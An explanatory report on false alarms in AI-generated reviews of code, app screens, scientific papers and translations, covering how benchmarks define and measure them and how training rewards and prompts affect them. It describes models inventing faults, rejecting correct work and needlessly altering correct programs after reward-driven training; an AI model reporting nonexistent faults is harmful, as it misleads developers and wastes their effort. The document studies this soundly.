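# Why language models report too many faults when they review work, and how the prompt changes this

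## What counts as a false alarm in a machine review

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can review work as well as produce it. Someone gives the model a program, a screen design or an essay along with a prompt (the written request), and the model returns a verdict, a list of problems, or both. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) searched the public record of GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and found more than 4.1 million accepted code changes that at least one of 25 AI tools had reviewed.

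Models report some faults that do not exist. Researchers study how common these false alarms are, what causes them and whether a different prompt would produce fewer. The answers depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm, and researchers use several incompatible definitions.

### A small example

Suppose a programmer has to meet this requirement: return the mean of a list of numbers, rounded to two decimal places, and return 0 if the list is empty. The programmer writes this in Python 3:

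```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
    return total / len(values)
```

An invented review of it might read:

- An empty list makes the function divide by zero and crash.
- Python's built-in `sum` would do the work of the loop in one line.
- Dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so `mean([1, 2])` returns 1 instead of 1.5.

The function is the *artifact*, the work under review. Each item in the list is a *finding*, a fault the reviewer reports. The finding about empty lists is right, since the function crashes when it should return 0. The remark about `sum` is true, but ignoring it does no harm, so it is a *nitpick*, a true finding too minor to act on. The claim about fractions is wrong because the call returns 1.5 in Python 3, though division did work that way in Python 2. A finding that reports a fault the artifact does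 not have is a *false positive*, or false alarm.

The review also misses a fault. The function never rounds, so `mean([1, 1, 2])` returns 1.3333333333333333 instead of the required 1.33. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here one out of two. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real faults, here one third if the nitpick about `sum` does not count as a fault and two thirds if it does.

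Published false alarm rates have the same ambiguity. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review system built for C++ code at a large video company. The system's models score each comment separately for being a nitpick and for describing a "fake problem", but the paper's false alarm rate combines irrelevant and erroneous comments. Readers therefore can't tell from a high rate whether the tool is reporting bugs that don't exist or issues that are trivial.

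A model can also produce *over-generation*, which means listing more findings than human annotators do for the same artifact. The three-item review would be an example if annotators wrote down only the two real faults in `mean`. The term refers only to the number of findings, so the extra ones may be right or wrong.

### Verdicts and lists

Reviewing can mean giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the whole artifact meets its requirement, or writing an open-ended list of findings. A prompt that requests only the verdict is a *verdict-only prompt*. The two tasks are easy to confuse because a single model answer often contains both, but they need different measures.

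A *false rejection* is a verdict that a correct artifact is faulty, and a *false acceptance* is a verdict that a faulty artifact is correct. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct artifacts that the reviewer rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty artifacts that it accepts. To measure both, researchers need correct and faulty artifacts with reliable labels. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of several hundred short Python tasks. They compared a verdict-only prompt with prompts that asked for more, including an *explain-and-fix prompt*, which asks for a verdict and, if it is negative, a reason and a corrected version.

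These rates don't measure whether the model's reasons are correct. A model that rejects `mean` only because of the imaginary problem with fractions gets full credit, because `mean` is faulty. If the function were repaired, the same mistaken claim would produce a false rejection. Nitpicks can also produce false rejections. Among the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, Jin and Chen list complaints about speed and readability that have no basis in the requirement.

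Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive class, so they call rejecting a correct program a "false negative" and accepting a buggy one a "false positive". Most people would expect the reverse from a reviewer looking for faults. On one of their benchmarks, they report that GPT-4o with the verdict-only prompt had a false-negative rate of 26.2%, which is the false-alarm rate, and a false-positive rate of 2.44%. From here on, this report uses "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which mean the same thing whichever class a paper treats as positive.

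These rates can't be calculated for individual findings in an open list, because nobody can count the faults that a reviewer rightly left out. Precision, recall and the number of false positives per artifact suit this task better. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change that other programmers review before it is added to the project. Half of the pull requests are "clean", with no known fault of substance, and any comment on a clean one counts as a false positive. For a clean change, listing faults is nearly the same task as accepting or rejecting it, since a list with anything on it works like a rejection.

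In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead have the model rank its own findings by severity, then check whether a bug that people had already confirmed is among the top *k*. With *k* at five, the best of their review agents found 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects. This measure limits how much a reviewer can gain by listing every possible fault. But it doesn't check whether the other four findings are real, so a review with one confirmed bug and four invented ones scores as well as a review with five real faults.

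### When a finding matches nothing on the list

To compute precision, someone must decide which findings are real. Most studies compare them with *reference annotations*, a list of faults usually compiled by people. A finding not on that list is an *unmatched finding*. It may be false, or it may be a fault the annotators missed. If the annotators of `mean` had noticed only the missing rounding, every finding in the review above would be unmatched and the review's precision would be zero, even though one finding describes a real crash.

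Human reviewers' lists of issues often leave out valid ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, started with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised in 200 pull requests. They had six models review the same changes and 80 software engineers check the results, and the engineers accepted another 1,114 issues. Scoring against the original list would have counted all of these as false positives. The engineers may have accepted claims they would not have raised themselves, so probably not all 1,114 were serious oversights. Even so, the original list left out so many accepted issues that it is a poor standard for measuring precision.

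The offline part of *CodeReviewBench* has a similar problem. Its reference list contains 136 issues in 50 pull requests, and Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns missing from it that at least three independent families of tools had raised. Agreement among tools is weak evidence that a concern is valid, because models may make the same mistakes. But when the researchers examined the most frequent of these concerns, many were genuine, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. At least three entries on the reference list were also wrong or debatable.

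Researchers treat unmatched findings differently. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng and colleagues count them all as false positives, although they first removed changes whose faults had come to light in later repairs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 30 artifacts in which a model planted errors, and counts even a correct finding about a fault that was already there as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figure, on the ground that one computed this way would be misleading. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) counts a finding that matches no human comment as "plausible" unless there is reason to call it fabricated, for instance because it refers to code that does not exist. The same review could therefore score much worse under the *SWR-Bench* rule than under this one.

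### Tests, experts and authors

Running the code is the firmest way to settle a finding, provided the finding makes a claim that a run can check. `mean([1, 2])` returns 1.5, which refutes the claim about fractions, and `mean([])` crashes, which confirms the claim about empty lists. But a run can't show whether `sum` is better than a loop, and much of code review concerns questions like that. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tried to turn 1,313 human review comments into tests and ended up with 234. Of these, 192 check the program's text for an expected change without running it. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a length limit on a database field and wanted a different type of field. Claude Code objected to the same limit but proposed a higher one, and it failed the test, which looked for the human's solution. Tests made from human comments also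 can't settle the extra findings, because they only check for what people had already noticed.

Tests can be wrong too. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's study and found that, in one of the three benchmarks, the published tests defined their checks but never ran them. All 533 of the supposedly correct programs passed, and so did 252 of the buggy ones. Farrag switched to stronger tests where they existed and still found 79 programs labelled correct that failed on valid inputs. One round of checks focused on programs that models had rejected and newly confirmed defects in 39 of them. In 29 of the 39, a model had named that defect, so its rejection was right even though the benchmark scored it as a false alarm. Farrag resolved such disputes by running the program on a specific input and comparing the result with the written requirement.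 This is the most convincing method in these studies for the strict question of whether a fault exists, but it needs short programs and clear requirements.

When no test applies, researchers rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), two raters sorted unmatched comments from ChatGPT into meaningful and not meaningful, and disagreed on 9 of the first 30. An outside expert may also not know what the project needs.

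The wording of the question also affects the count. For *CodeReviewBench*, experts read 150 comments from 11 tools and rated 36 accurate, 34 inaccurate and 80 partly accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that 60.7% identified real issues, counting the 36 accurate comments and 55 partly accurate ones that the experts had marked down only because a later edit had already fixed the fault. This correction seems fair, but counting only the comments rated accurate would give 24%, and including all the partly accurate ones would give 77%.

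Another way to judge a finding is to check whether the work's author acted on it. The main part of *CodeReviewBench* counts a suggestion as useful if the author then changes the code to address it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) tracks review comments on GitHub in much the same way. The method scales to hundreds of thousands of changes, and authors know their own projects. But a finding looks false if the author agrees with it but postpones the repair. Zhang and colleagues filter out cases where no human did anything visible after the tool's review, since that may only mean that nobody read it. Such cases made up more than half of the accepted changes they examined.

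When an author acts on a finding, that doesn't prove the fault was real either. The author of `mean` might switch to `sum` because it takes ten seconds, and leave the crash alone because the list is never empty in practice. Across 11 tools, the ranking by authors' actions agreed fairly well with the ranking by expert ratings (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement). That supports using authors' actions to compare tools, but gives much weaker support for using them to decide whether a given finding is true. Two of the paper's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

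### How the share of faulty work changes the odds

Even with perfect labels, a developer can't work out how often a rejection is wrong from the false-rejection rate alone, because this also depends on *prevalence*, the share of artifacts under review that are faulty.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, 10 of which are faulty. It catches 9 of the faulty programs, but it also rejects 10% of the 90 correct ones, which is another 9. Half of its 18 rejections are therefore wrong, even though its false-rejection rate is only 10%.

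In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *r* the share of faulty artifacts that the reviewer rejects (its recall) and *f* its false-rejection rate, then the share of rejections that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

At 30% prevalence, the same reviewer catches 27 of the 30 faulty programs and rejects 7 of the 70 correct ones, so 7 of its 34 rejections, about 21%, are wrong. On a benchmark that pairs every correct program with a buggy one, prevalence is 50% and one rejection in ten is wrong. In a project where 1% of programs are faulty, eleven in twelve rejections are wrong. Precision from a benchmark therefore does not carry over to a project with a different share of faulty work. It is better to combine *r* and *f* from the benchmark with an estimate of *p* for the project, though *r* and *f* may also shift if real faults are subtler than planted ones.

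Farrag did this calculation for six models that reviewed short Python and Java functions with an explain-and-fix prompt. If 10% of the programs were defective, 34.7% of the models' rejections would be of correct code. If 30% were defective, the share would be 12.1%. These figures use the labels after the final round of corrections, which may make the models look slightly better than they are, because the search for hidden defects focused on programs they had rejected. With the earlier labels, the shares are 59.2% and 27.3%. Correcting the labels therefore lowered the share of wrong rejections at 10% prevalence by about 25 percentage points, compared with the 32 points from tripling the prevalence under the earlier labels.

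## How many findings models list compared with people

When someone asks a model for a list of faults instead of a verdict, the list is often two to three times as long as a person's. Researchers have seen this in reviews of code, app screens and written answers. But in other tasks, some models mark far fewer errors than people do.

### Code changes

In the fullest comparison for code, Crupi and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, with human reviewers of open-source Java and Python projects. They collected 739 human comments on 240 pull requests and discarded 292 that were unclear or recommended nothing, such as a "thank you". That left 447 comments on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT then reviewed the same 179 pull requests, given the original code and the proposed change for each file that had received one of those comments.

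Crupi and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as an expert reviewer, list any issue it saw in each change, be brief, and answer "none" if the change was fine. Despite the request for brevity, ChatGPT wrote 1,290 comments, about 7.2 per pull request, compared with 2.5 from people. It approved only 4% of the pull requests without comment, but approving many more would have been a mistake, since people had found something to improve in every one.

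The paper puts ChatGPT's total at about 2.4 times the human total. Dividing 1,290 by 447 gives 2.9, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both ratios are rough because the two counts aren't directly comparable. The researchers removed about 40% of the human comments before counting, while ChatGPT's total includes every remark, even those that only describe the change. On the other hand, ChatGPT saw only files that people had commented on, so it couldn't add comments about the rest.

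ChatGPT's longer lists mostly did not include what the people had found. It made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 of the 447 cases, or 10%. In another 58 it pointed to the same kind of issue in the same place but was vague or proposed a different solution, which brings the total to 23%. One miss came from Apache Flink, a data-processing system. A programmer had replaced a value of type `Time` with one of type `Duration` but left `TIME` in its name. The human reviewer asked for a matching name, but ChatGPT recommended nothing.

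Crupi and colleagues also tried two other kinds of prompt. A prompt with much more of the surrounding code lowered the rate of full matches to 4%. They also wrote narrow prompts for three kinds of issue that ChatGPT had always missed: poor method names, unhelpful error messages and wrong conditions in `if` statements. To check method names, they asked whether the names of the affected functions were appropriate and told ChatGPT to answer "ok" if they were. It answered "ok" every time, although a human reviewer had objected in each case.

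The same model wrote seven comments when asked for any issue but found nothing wrong when asked about one specific issue. This suggests that the open-ended request contributes to the surplus of findings, and that a general tendency to find fault may not fully explain it. The test is small, and it can't measure false alarms because it includes no cases where "ok" was the right answer.

### What ChatGPT's extra comments said

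Of the 1,290 comments, 1,189 did not even partially match anything a person had written. The most common topic was bugs and error handling, which came up in unmatched comments on 70% of the pull requests. Documentation came up on 38% and performance on 36%.

Two of the researchers examined a sample of 292 unmatched comments. (This is a different set from the 292 human comments they had discarded.) Besides their original labels, meaningful and not meaningful, they added categories for comments that were not wrong, just too general to act on. The final count was:

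| Judgement | Comments | Share of all 292 | Share of the 269 judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 39% | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 23% | 25% |
| Generic | 86 | 29% | 32% |
| Not evaluated | 23 | 8% | – |

The paper gives the share of meaningful comments as both 40% and 43% because it uses two denominators. The 40% is 115 out of all 292 comments, rounded up. The 43% leaves out the 23 comments that the researchers could not judge without knowing the project better. It is the better estimate, since including those 23 in the total amounts to counting them as not meaningful.

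In one of the meaningful comments, ChatGPT pointed out a bug that the human reviewer had missed in Certbot, a tool that manages security certificates for websites. The new code shortened two pieces of text if they were too long, one listing the domains whose certificates it had renewed and one listing the failures, but it stored the shortened list of failures under the name of the other list. Other meaningful comments were more modest, such as a suggestion to record the details of an error along with the warning about it.

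One of the comments that were not meaningful complained that two new log messages would duplicate each other, but they sat in different branches of an `if` statement, so only one could ever appear. That comment is a false positive in the strict sense, but the researchers defined the category more broadly, as comments that were not relevant to the change. The generic group contains 44 comments that suggested further changes without identifying a problem, 34 that amounted to asking "are you sure?" and 8 that only summarised what the programmer had done.

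### App screens and written answers

An older comparison, from interface design, is less favorable to models. To build *UICrit*, a dataset of design criticism, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had seven designers review 983 mobile app screens, one designer per screen. Each designer first wrote their own comments, then marked which of the comments by Google's Gemini Pro Vision on the same screen were valid.

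Gemini wrote 5,927 comments, about six per screen, while the designers wrote about 2,800, a little under three per screen. The designers accepted 776 of Gemini's comments, or 13.1%, but 520 of those repeated something the designer had already written. Only 256, about 4% of Gemini's total, were both acceptable and new.

Several features of the set-up may have made Gemini look worse. Its prompt included three sets of design guidelines, which may have lengthened its lists. A single designer decided each case, just after finishing their own list, and six of the seven designers had two years of professional experience or less. A rejected comment was also not necessarily false, since a designer could have rejected it for being unhelpful.

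A smaller test with more experienced judges was kinder to Gemini, though it kept the same order. Six design experts rated comments on six screens, giving 1 for a valid comment, 0.5 for a partly valid one and 0 for an invalid one. The score also took account of whether the comment marked the right area of the screen. Gemini's 29 comments averaged 0.31 and the human designers' 17 averaged 0.75. Multiplying these out, the designers earned about 13 points in total and Gemini about 9, so Gemini's extra comments did not make up for their lower quality. The experts' agreement with one another was only fair, and the designers' own score of 0.75 shows how often one designer rejects another's criticism. (Worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini's score and shortened its lists.)

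Newer models have improved on this only slightly. Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, report scores on the same dataset for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which received worked examples:

| Source of the comments | Comments | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision (2024) | 29 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 0.37 |
| PerceptUI, a small model trained on human judgements of interfaces | 16 | 0.54 |
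| Human designers | 17 | 0.75 |

The figures for Gemini and the human designers match those from 2024, so Bougie and colleagues appear to have carried them over instead of rating everything again. If different people rated the newer models, a gap as small as the one between 0.31 and 0.37 may not reflect a real difference. The gap between the general-purpose models and the designers is much larger. The models with the shorter lists have the higher scores, but six screens are too few to establish a pattern.

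In *The Critique of Critique* (2024), Sun, Li and colleagues split criticisms of flawed answers to questions, reasoning problems and similar tasks into the smallest pieces of information that could stand alone. Human criticisms contained 3.31 pieces on average, and those by models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 contained 8.10. That is 2.4 times as many, which happens to be the ratio that Crupi and colleagues give for code. But a piece may be an explanation or a suggestion rather than a finding, so part of the difference could come from wordier descriptions of the same faults.

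### Tasks in which models mark fewer errors

In some studies, people and models mark the exact words that contain an error, which makes their counts easier to compare. In these studies, the models' surplus over people is much less consistent.

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared the errors that people and language models marked in short promotional hotel summaries, which a language model had written from longer descriptions. Paid online workers marked statements that were misleading, or that the description contradicted or did not support. Two workers marked each summary, giving two full sets of marks with 320 and 315 errors. In the same summaries, Gemma 3 marked 178 errors and GPT-4o marked 556. o3-mini marked very few, but those it marked were accurate.

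However, the human count was not a reliable standard. Only 24% of the workers passed checks designed to catch inattention. Experts from the hotel business examined 60 of the workers' marks and found no error in 32. The workers tended to mark a statement as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find the supporting passage, especially in long descriptions. Gemma 3's lower count may therefore be closer to the true number of errors than the workers' count. GPT-4o's count looks worse, because it marked far more errors than workers who were already marking too many. Schmidtová and colleagues add that GPT-4o's stated reasons were often nonsensical.

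A larger comparison shows that the same model can mark too much in one task and too little in another. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same guidelines as human annotators for three tasks. These were to find errors in translations that professional translators had already checked, errors in short texts that models had written from data such as weather forecasts and football results, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The propaganda task isn't fault-finding in the usual sense, but it involves the same kind of marking.

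| Task | Marks per text by people | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation errors | 0.7 | 0.8 (Gemini 2.0) | 2.3 (Llama 3.3) |
| Errors in texts written from data | 2.5 | 1.2 (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.7 (Llama 3.3) |
| Propaganda techniques | 14.2 | 2.4 (GPT-4o) | 18.5 (Gemini 2.0) |

All six models marked more translation errors than the professionals did. Only one exceeded the human count for texts written from data, and only one did so for propaganda. GPT-4o marked more than twice as many translation errors as people, but only about a sixth as many propaganda techniques. So a model that over-reports on one kind of work may not do so on another.

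The translation results also suggest that over-generation is worst when people find few errors. The professionals found no errors in 66% of the translations, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o left only 6% and 7% unmarked. Across the eight target languages for which Kasner and colleagues give separate figures, the human average ranged from 0.2 errors per translation in Japanese and Chinese to 2.5 in Icelandic, while the models' average stayed between 1.1 and 1.9. In Icelandic, the models marked fewer errors than the professionals did.

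One explanation is that models tend to return a moderate number of findings whatever the quality of the text, and so report too many on good work and too few on bad work. The professionals may also have applied different standards in different languages, so these figures alone can't confirm this explanation. But if it is right, a surplus measured on faulty work will understate how much models over-report on mostly sound work.

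Models and people can mark similar numbers of errors without marking the same ones. Kasner and colleagues checked samples of the models' marks by hand, and those they judged correct overlapped only 24% with human marks of the same error type, or 51% when type was ignored. They then checked 108 human marks on the texts written from data, using the same method as for 108 model marks. They judged 49 of the human marks fully correct and 31 incorrect, compared with 52 and 26 of the model marks. Most of the rest were partly correct or had the wrong error type. The human annotators had passed a qualifying test, but their marks were no more reliable than the models'.

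The average for the models combines very different results. Three of the six were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Only 2 of their 54 marks were incorrect, compared with 24 of 54 for the other three. The samples were small and drew equally on every error type, so the exact rates won't hold in general. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that false-alarm figures from older models without such reasoning, including GPT-4 Turbo, may overstate the problem for later ones.

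### Scientific papers

Reviews of scientific papers provide the best evidence on whether experts agree with a model's criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant and backed by enough evidence.

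The models averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, compared with 8.8 for people, but Kim and colleagues limited the models to five, so this doesn't show how many they would list without a limit. The models' criticisms were incorrect more often than those of the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Yet 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for that reviewer. The format may have helped, since the models had to support each claim with quotations, while human reviewers could write as they pleased. Three of the recurring weaknesses that the scientists described accounted for most of the models' incorrect criticisms, and one of these was exaggerating minor issues.

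This study also measured how often two people raise the same issue, which the code review comparison did not. A human reviewer raised 25.8% of the issues that another human reviewer of the same paper raised, and a single model raised 27.1%. Low overlap is therefore normal between competent reviewers, at least for scientific papers, so ChatGPT's failure to repeat most of the human comments on code is weaker evidence against it than it seems from the 10% figure.

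About a quarter of the models' criticisms resembled nothing that any human reviewer had written. The share was 92% for ChatGPT's code comments. The limit of five criticisms may explain part of the difference, if models put their most obvious criticisms first. The models were also newer, and each paper had about three human reviewers who wrote long reviews, so the models' criticisms had more to match.

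Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, come closest to scoring a model's list against errors that experts have confirmed. They built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers that had been through peer review. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second pass removed findings that looked false. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and found at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

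Most of the checker's findings held up when examined, even though it found fault with nearly everything. Members of the research team examined 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They considered 86 of these substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or seriously confuse a reader. The other 177 were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typing error in a formula. The judges had built the checker, so they had a stake in the result. They also drew the 60 papers from those in which it had reported something substantive, so its precision may differ on other papers.

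Long lists of findings still miss many errors. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and individual systems caught between 30 and 71. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found between 61% and 81% of the planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, while two smaller specialised reviewers found less than 3%. These rates measure only recall. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system could have ranked first in that study by reporting every possible fault.

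### How much of the surplus is false

Two of these studies separate false findings from minor ones. Their categories don't line up exactly, but the results are close enough to give a rough answer:

| Findings that experts judged | False or irrelevant | Minor or too vague | Worth attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's unmatched code comments (Crupi and colleagues) | 25% | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-5's reported mistakes in published papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | 17% | 56% | 27% |

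On this evidence, between a sixth and a quarter of the extra findings are false. Roughly a third to a half are true but minor, or too vague to be either true or false. The rest, roughly 30% to 40%, are things that people missed and would probably want to know. GPT-5 had the lower share of false findings, partly because its second pass had already removed some bad ones and partly because it reported only objective mistakes. The 43% for code probably overstates the share of serious oversights, since it includes small improvements as well as real bugs.

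Reviews of app screens don't fit this estimate. Besides 520 comments that repeated the designers' own, Gemini made 5,407 others, and the designers accepted fewer than 5% of those. Nobody recorded how many of the comments they didn't accept were false and how many were merely unhelpful. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored low on the same dataset, which suggests that Gemini's age isn't the whole explanation. Design has fewer objective standards than code or mathematics, and even designers often reject each other's criticism.

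In code review, ChatGPT wrote about 6.6 unmatched comments per pull request. If the sample that Crupi and colleagues examined is representative, about 2.8 of these were meaningful, slightly more than the 2.5 comments that people had written. To find them, a developer would also have to read 1.7 comments that were wrong or irrelevant and 2.1 that were too general to use.

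## How training and the request itself lead a model to invent faults

The false findings in these reviews have four possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once. Training may have rewarded the model for finding faults. A request to "find the problems" implies that there are some, and the model may respond as if that were true. The model may be guessing about code or intentions it can't see. Or it may report a fault because similar work often has it, without checking that this piece does. Few experiments separate these explanations cleanly.

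### Training on human preferences

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If raters like thorough reviews and can't easily tell false findings from true ones, this process should teach the chatbot to list more faults, real or not.

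*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes what one such process rewarded. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT is far behind current models, but the paper explains what the raters saw and how their ratings became a reward.

To get code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

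The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one built from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on these questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one "fake problem"?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other three?

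Contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. But the reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking, so an invented fault reduced a critique's reward only to the extent that it lowered that ranking. Raters also agreed much more about whether a critique included the known bug than about the other questions, which suggests they could judge that part more reliably.

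Raters accepted false findings in exchange for other qualities. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, even though CriticGPT's contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often. The paper describes CriticGPT's absolute rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as "still quite high".

However, CriticGPT invented fewer faults than ordinary ChatGPT did with the same prompt. The researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version. So preference training can reduce false alarms, at least when raters have a known bug to look for and answer a direct question about fake ones. ChatGPT's general preference training may have increased false alarms, but this is an inference, because McAleese and colleagues did not test a model without that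 training.

CriticGPT also had little practice at reviewing sound work, because most of its training programs contained an inserted bug. The researchers inserted bugs because many unaltered programs have no severe fault to find, and critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse.

CriticGPT later reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was therefore finding real faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections did not lower the rating substantially. Some of those were probably true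 but minor.

### Making a critique longer or shorter

McAleese and colleagues also developed a way to control how many faults CriticGPT lists. Each of its comments begins with a *highlight*, a quoted passage from the work under review. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic keep quoting passages and then chooses among the resulting critiques:

1. Insert the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to pick a passage to comment on. Generate four continuations.
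2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Delete the marker that ends each critique, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Insert the opening marker again to force another comment, and generate four continuations of each critique.
4. Keep scoring and extending in this way until there have been four rounds.
5. From all the critiques generated, pick the one with the highest combined score.

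The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. The combined score is

`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights`

where `rm_score` is the reward model's score and `num_highlights` is the number of highlights. `LENGTH_MODIFIER` sets how much each extra highlight is worth. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 2.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 1.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6.

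The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Longer critiques were more likely to cover every serious problem, but also to contain a nitpick or an invented bug. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision.

Some of this trade-off arises because raters recorded whether a critique contained *at least one* fake problem, which becomes more likely as comments are added. If every comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, 19% of critiques with two comments will contain a false one, compared with 41% of critiques with five. The trade-off would appear even if the fifth comment were as reliable as the first.

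The search also forces a highlight at the start, so it cannot return an empty list, even for a flawless program. That pressure to find fault comes from the procedure, not from anything the model learned.

### Rewards that don't depend on raters

Several later projects train critics with automatic rewards. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to write feedback that helps a second model correct its program. Automatic rewards like this one remove the influence of raters' preference for thoroughness, but they can still encourage false alarms.

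*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such rewards, using a small model and school mathematics problems. One reward gave the critic 1 point if its feedback led the second model to turn a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and nothing if the final answer was wrong. The resulting critic was too aggressive. It helped the second model correct more wrong answers, but also kept leading it to change right answers to wrong ones.

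Suppose, for simplicity, that criticism always repairs a wrong answer and always spoils a right one, and let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong. Criticising earns *p* points on average, and approving earns 0.2(1 − *p*). Criticising therefore earns more whenever *p* is above one sixth, so the critic should object to many answers that are probably right. If every right final answer earned 1 point, the threshold would be one half.

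Rewarding right final answers equally made the critic too conservative, and it let too many errors through. Xi and colleagues got better results by rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts at first and adding the reward for useful feedback later. *DeepCritic* (2025) uses a similar balance in its main evaluation score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that rejects everything scores zero.

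*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that critic models trained on pairs of critiques, with a language model choosing the better of each pair, often wrote more thorough analyses but gave vaguer suggestions. That fits the idea that preference training rewards the appearance of thoroughness, although a vague suggestion isn't necessarily false.

The strongest evidence that training can cause false alarms comes from program repair. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three models on programs that all contained a bug, and rewarded the models only when the repaired program passed its tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. They repeated the experiment with an extra reward for fixing the bug without changing lines unnecessarily.

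| Model | Correct programs left alone before this training | After rewarding passed tests | After also rewarding precise repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Rewarding only passed tests made all three models more likely to alter correct code. The extra reward made them less likely to do so, although neither kind of training included a correct program. Since the reward was the main difference between the two, this is direct evidence that the choice of reward affects how often models alter correct code.

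Zhan and colleagues describe these unnecessary edits as hallucinated bugs, but a model might tidy a program without judging it faulty. Many of the edits were harmless. After training on passed tests alone, the 9B model altered correct programs more often but broke fewer of them (11.4%, down from 18.7%). GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, left only 48.0% of the correct programs unchanged and broke 9.3%.

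### Going along with the request

A request to fix a program implies that it is broken. If models tend to accept such premises, they should report more faults in sound work when the request implies there is one, sometimes even in work they could recognise as correct.

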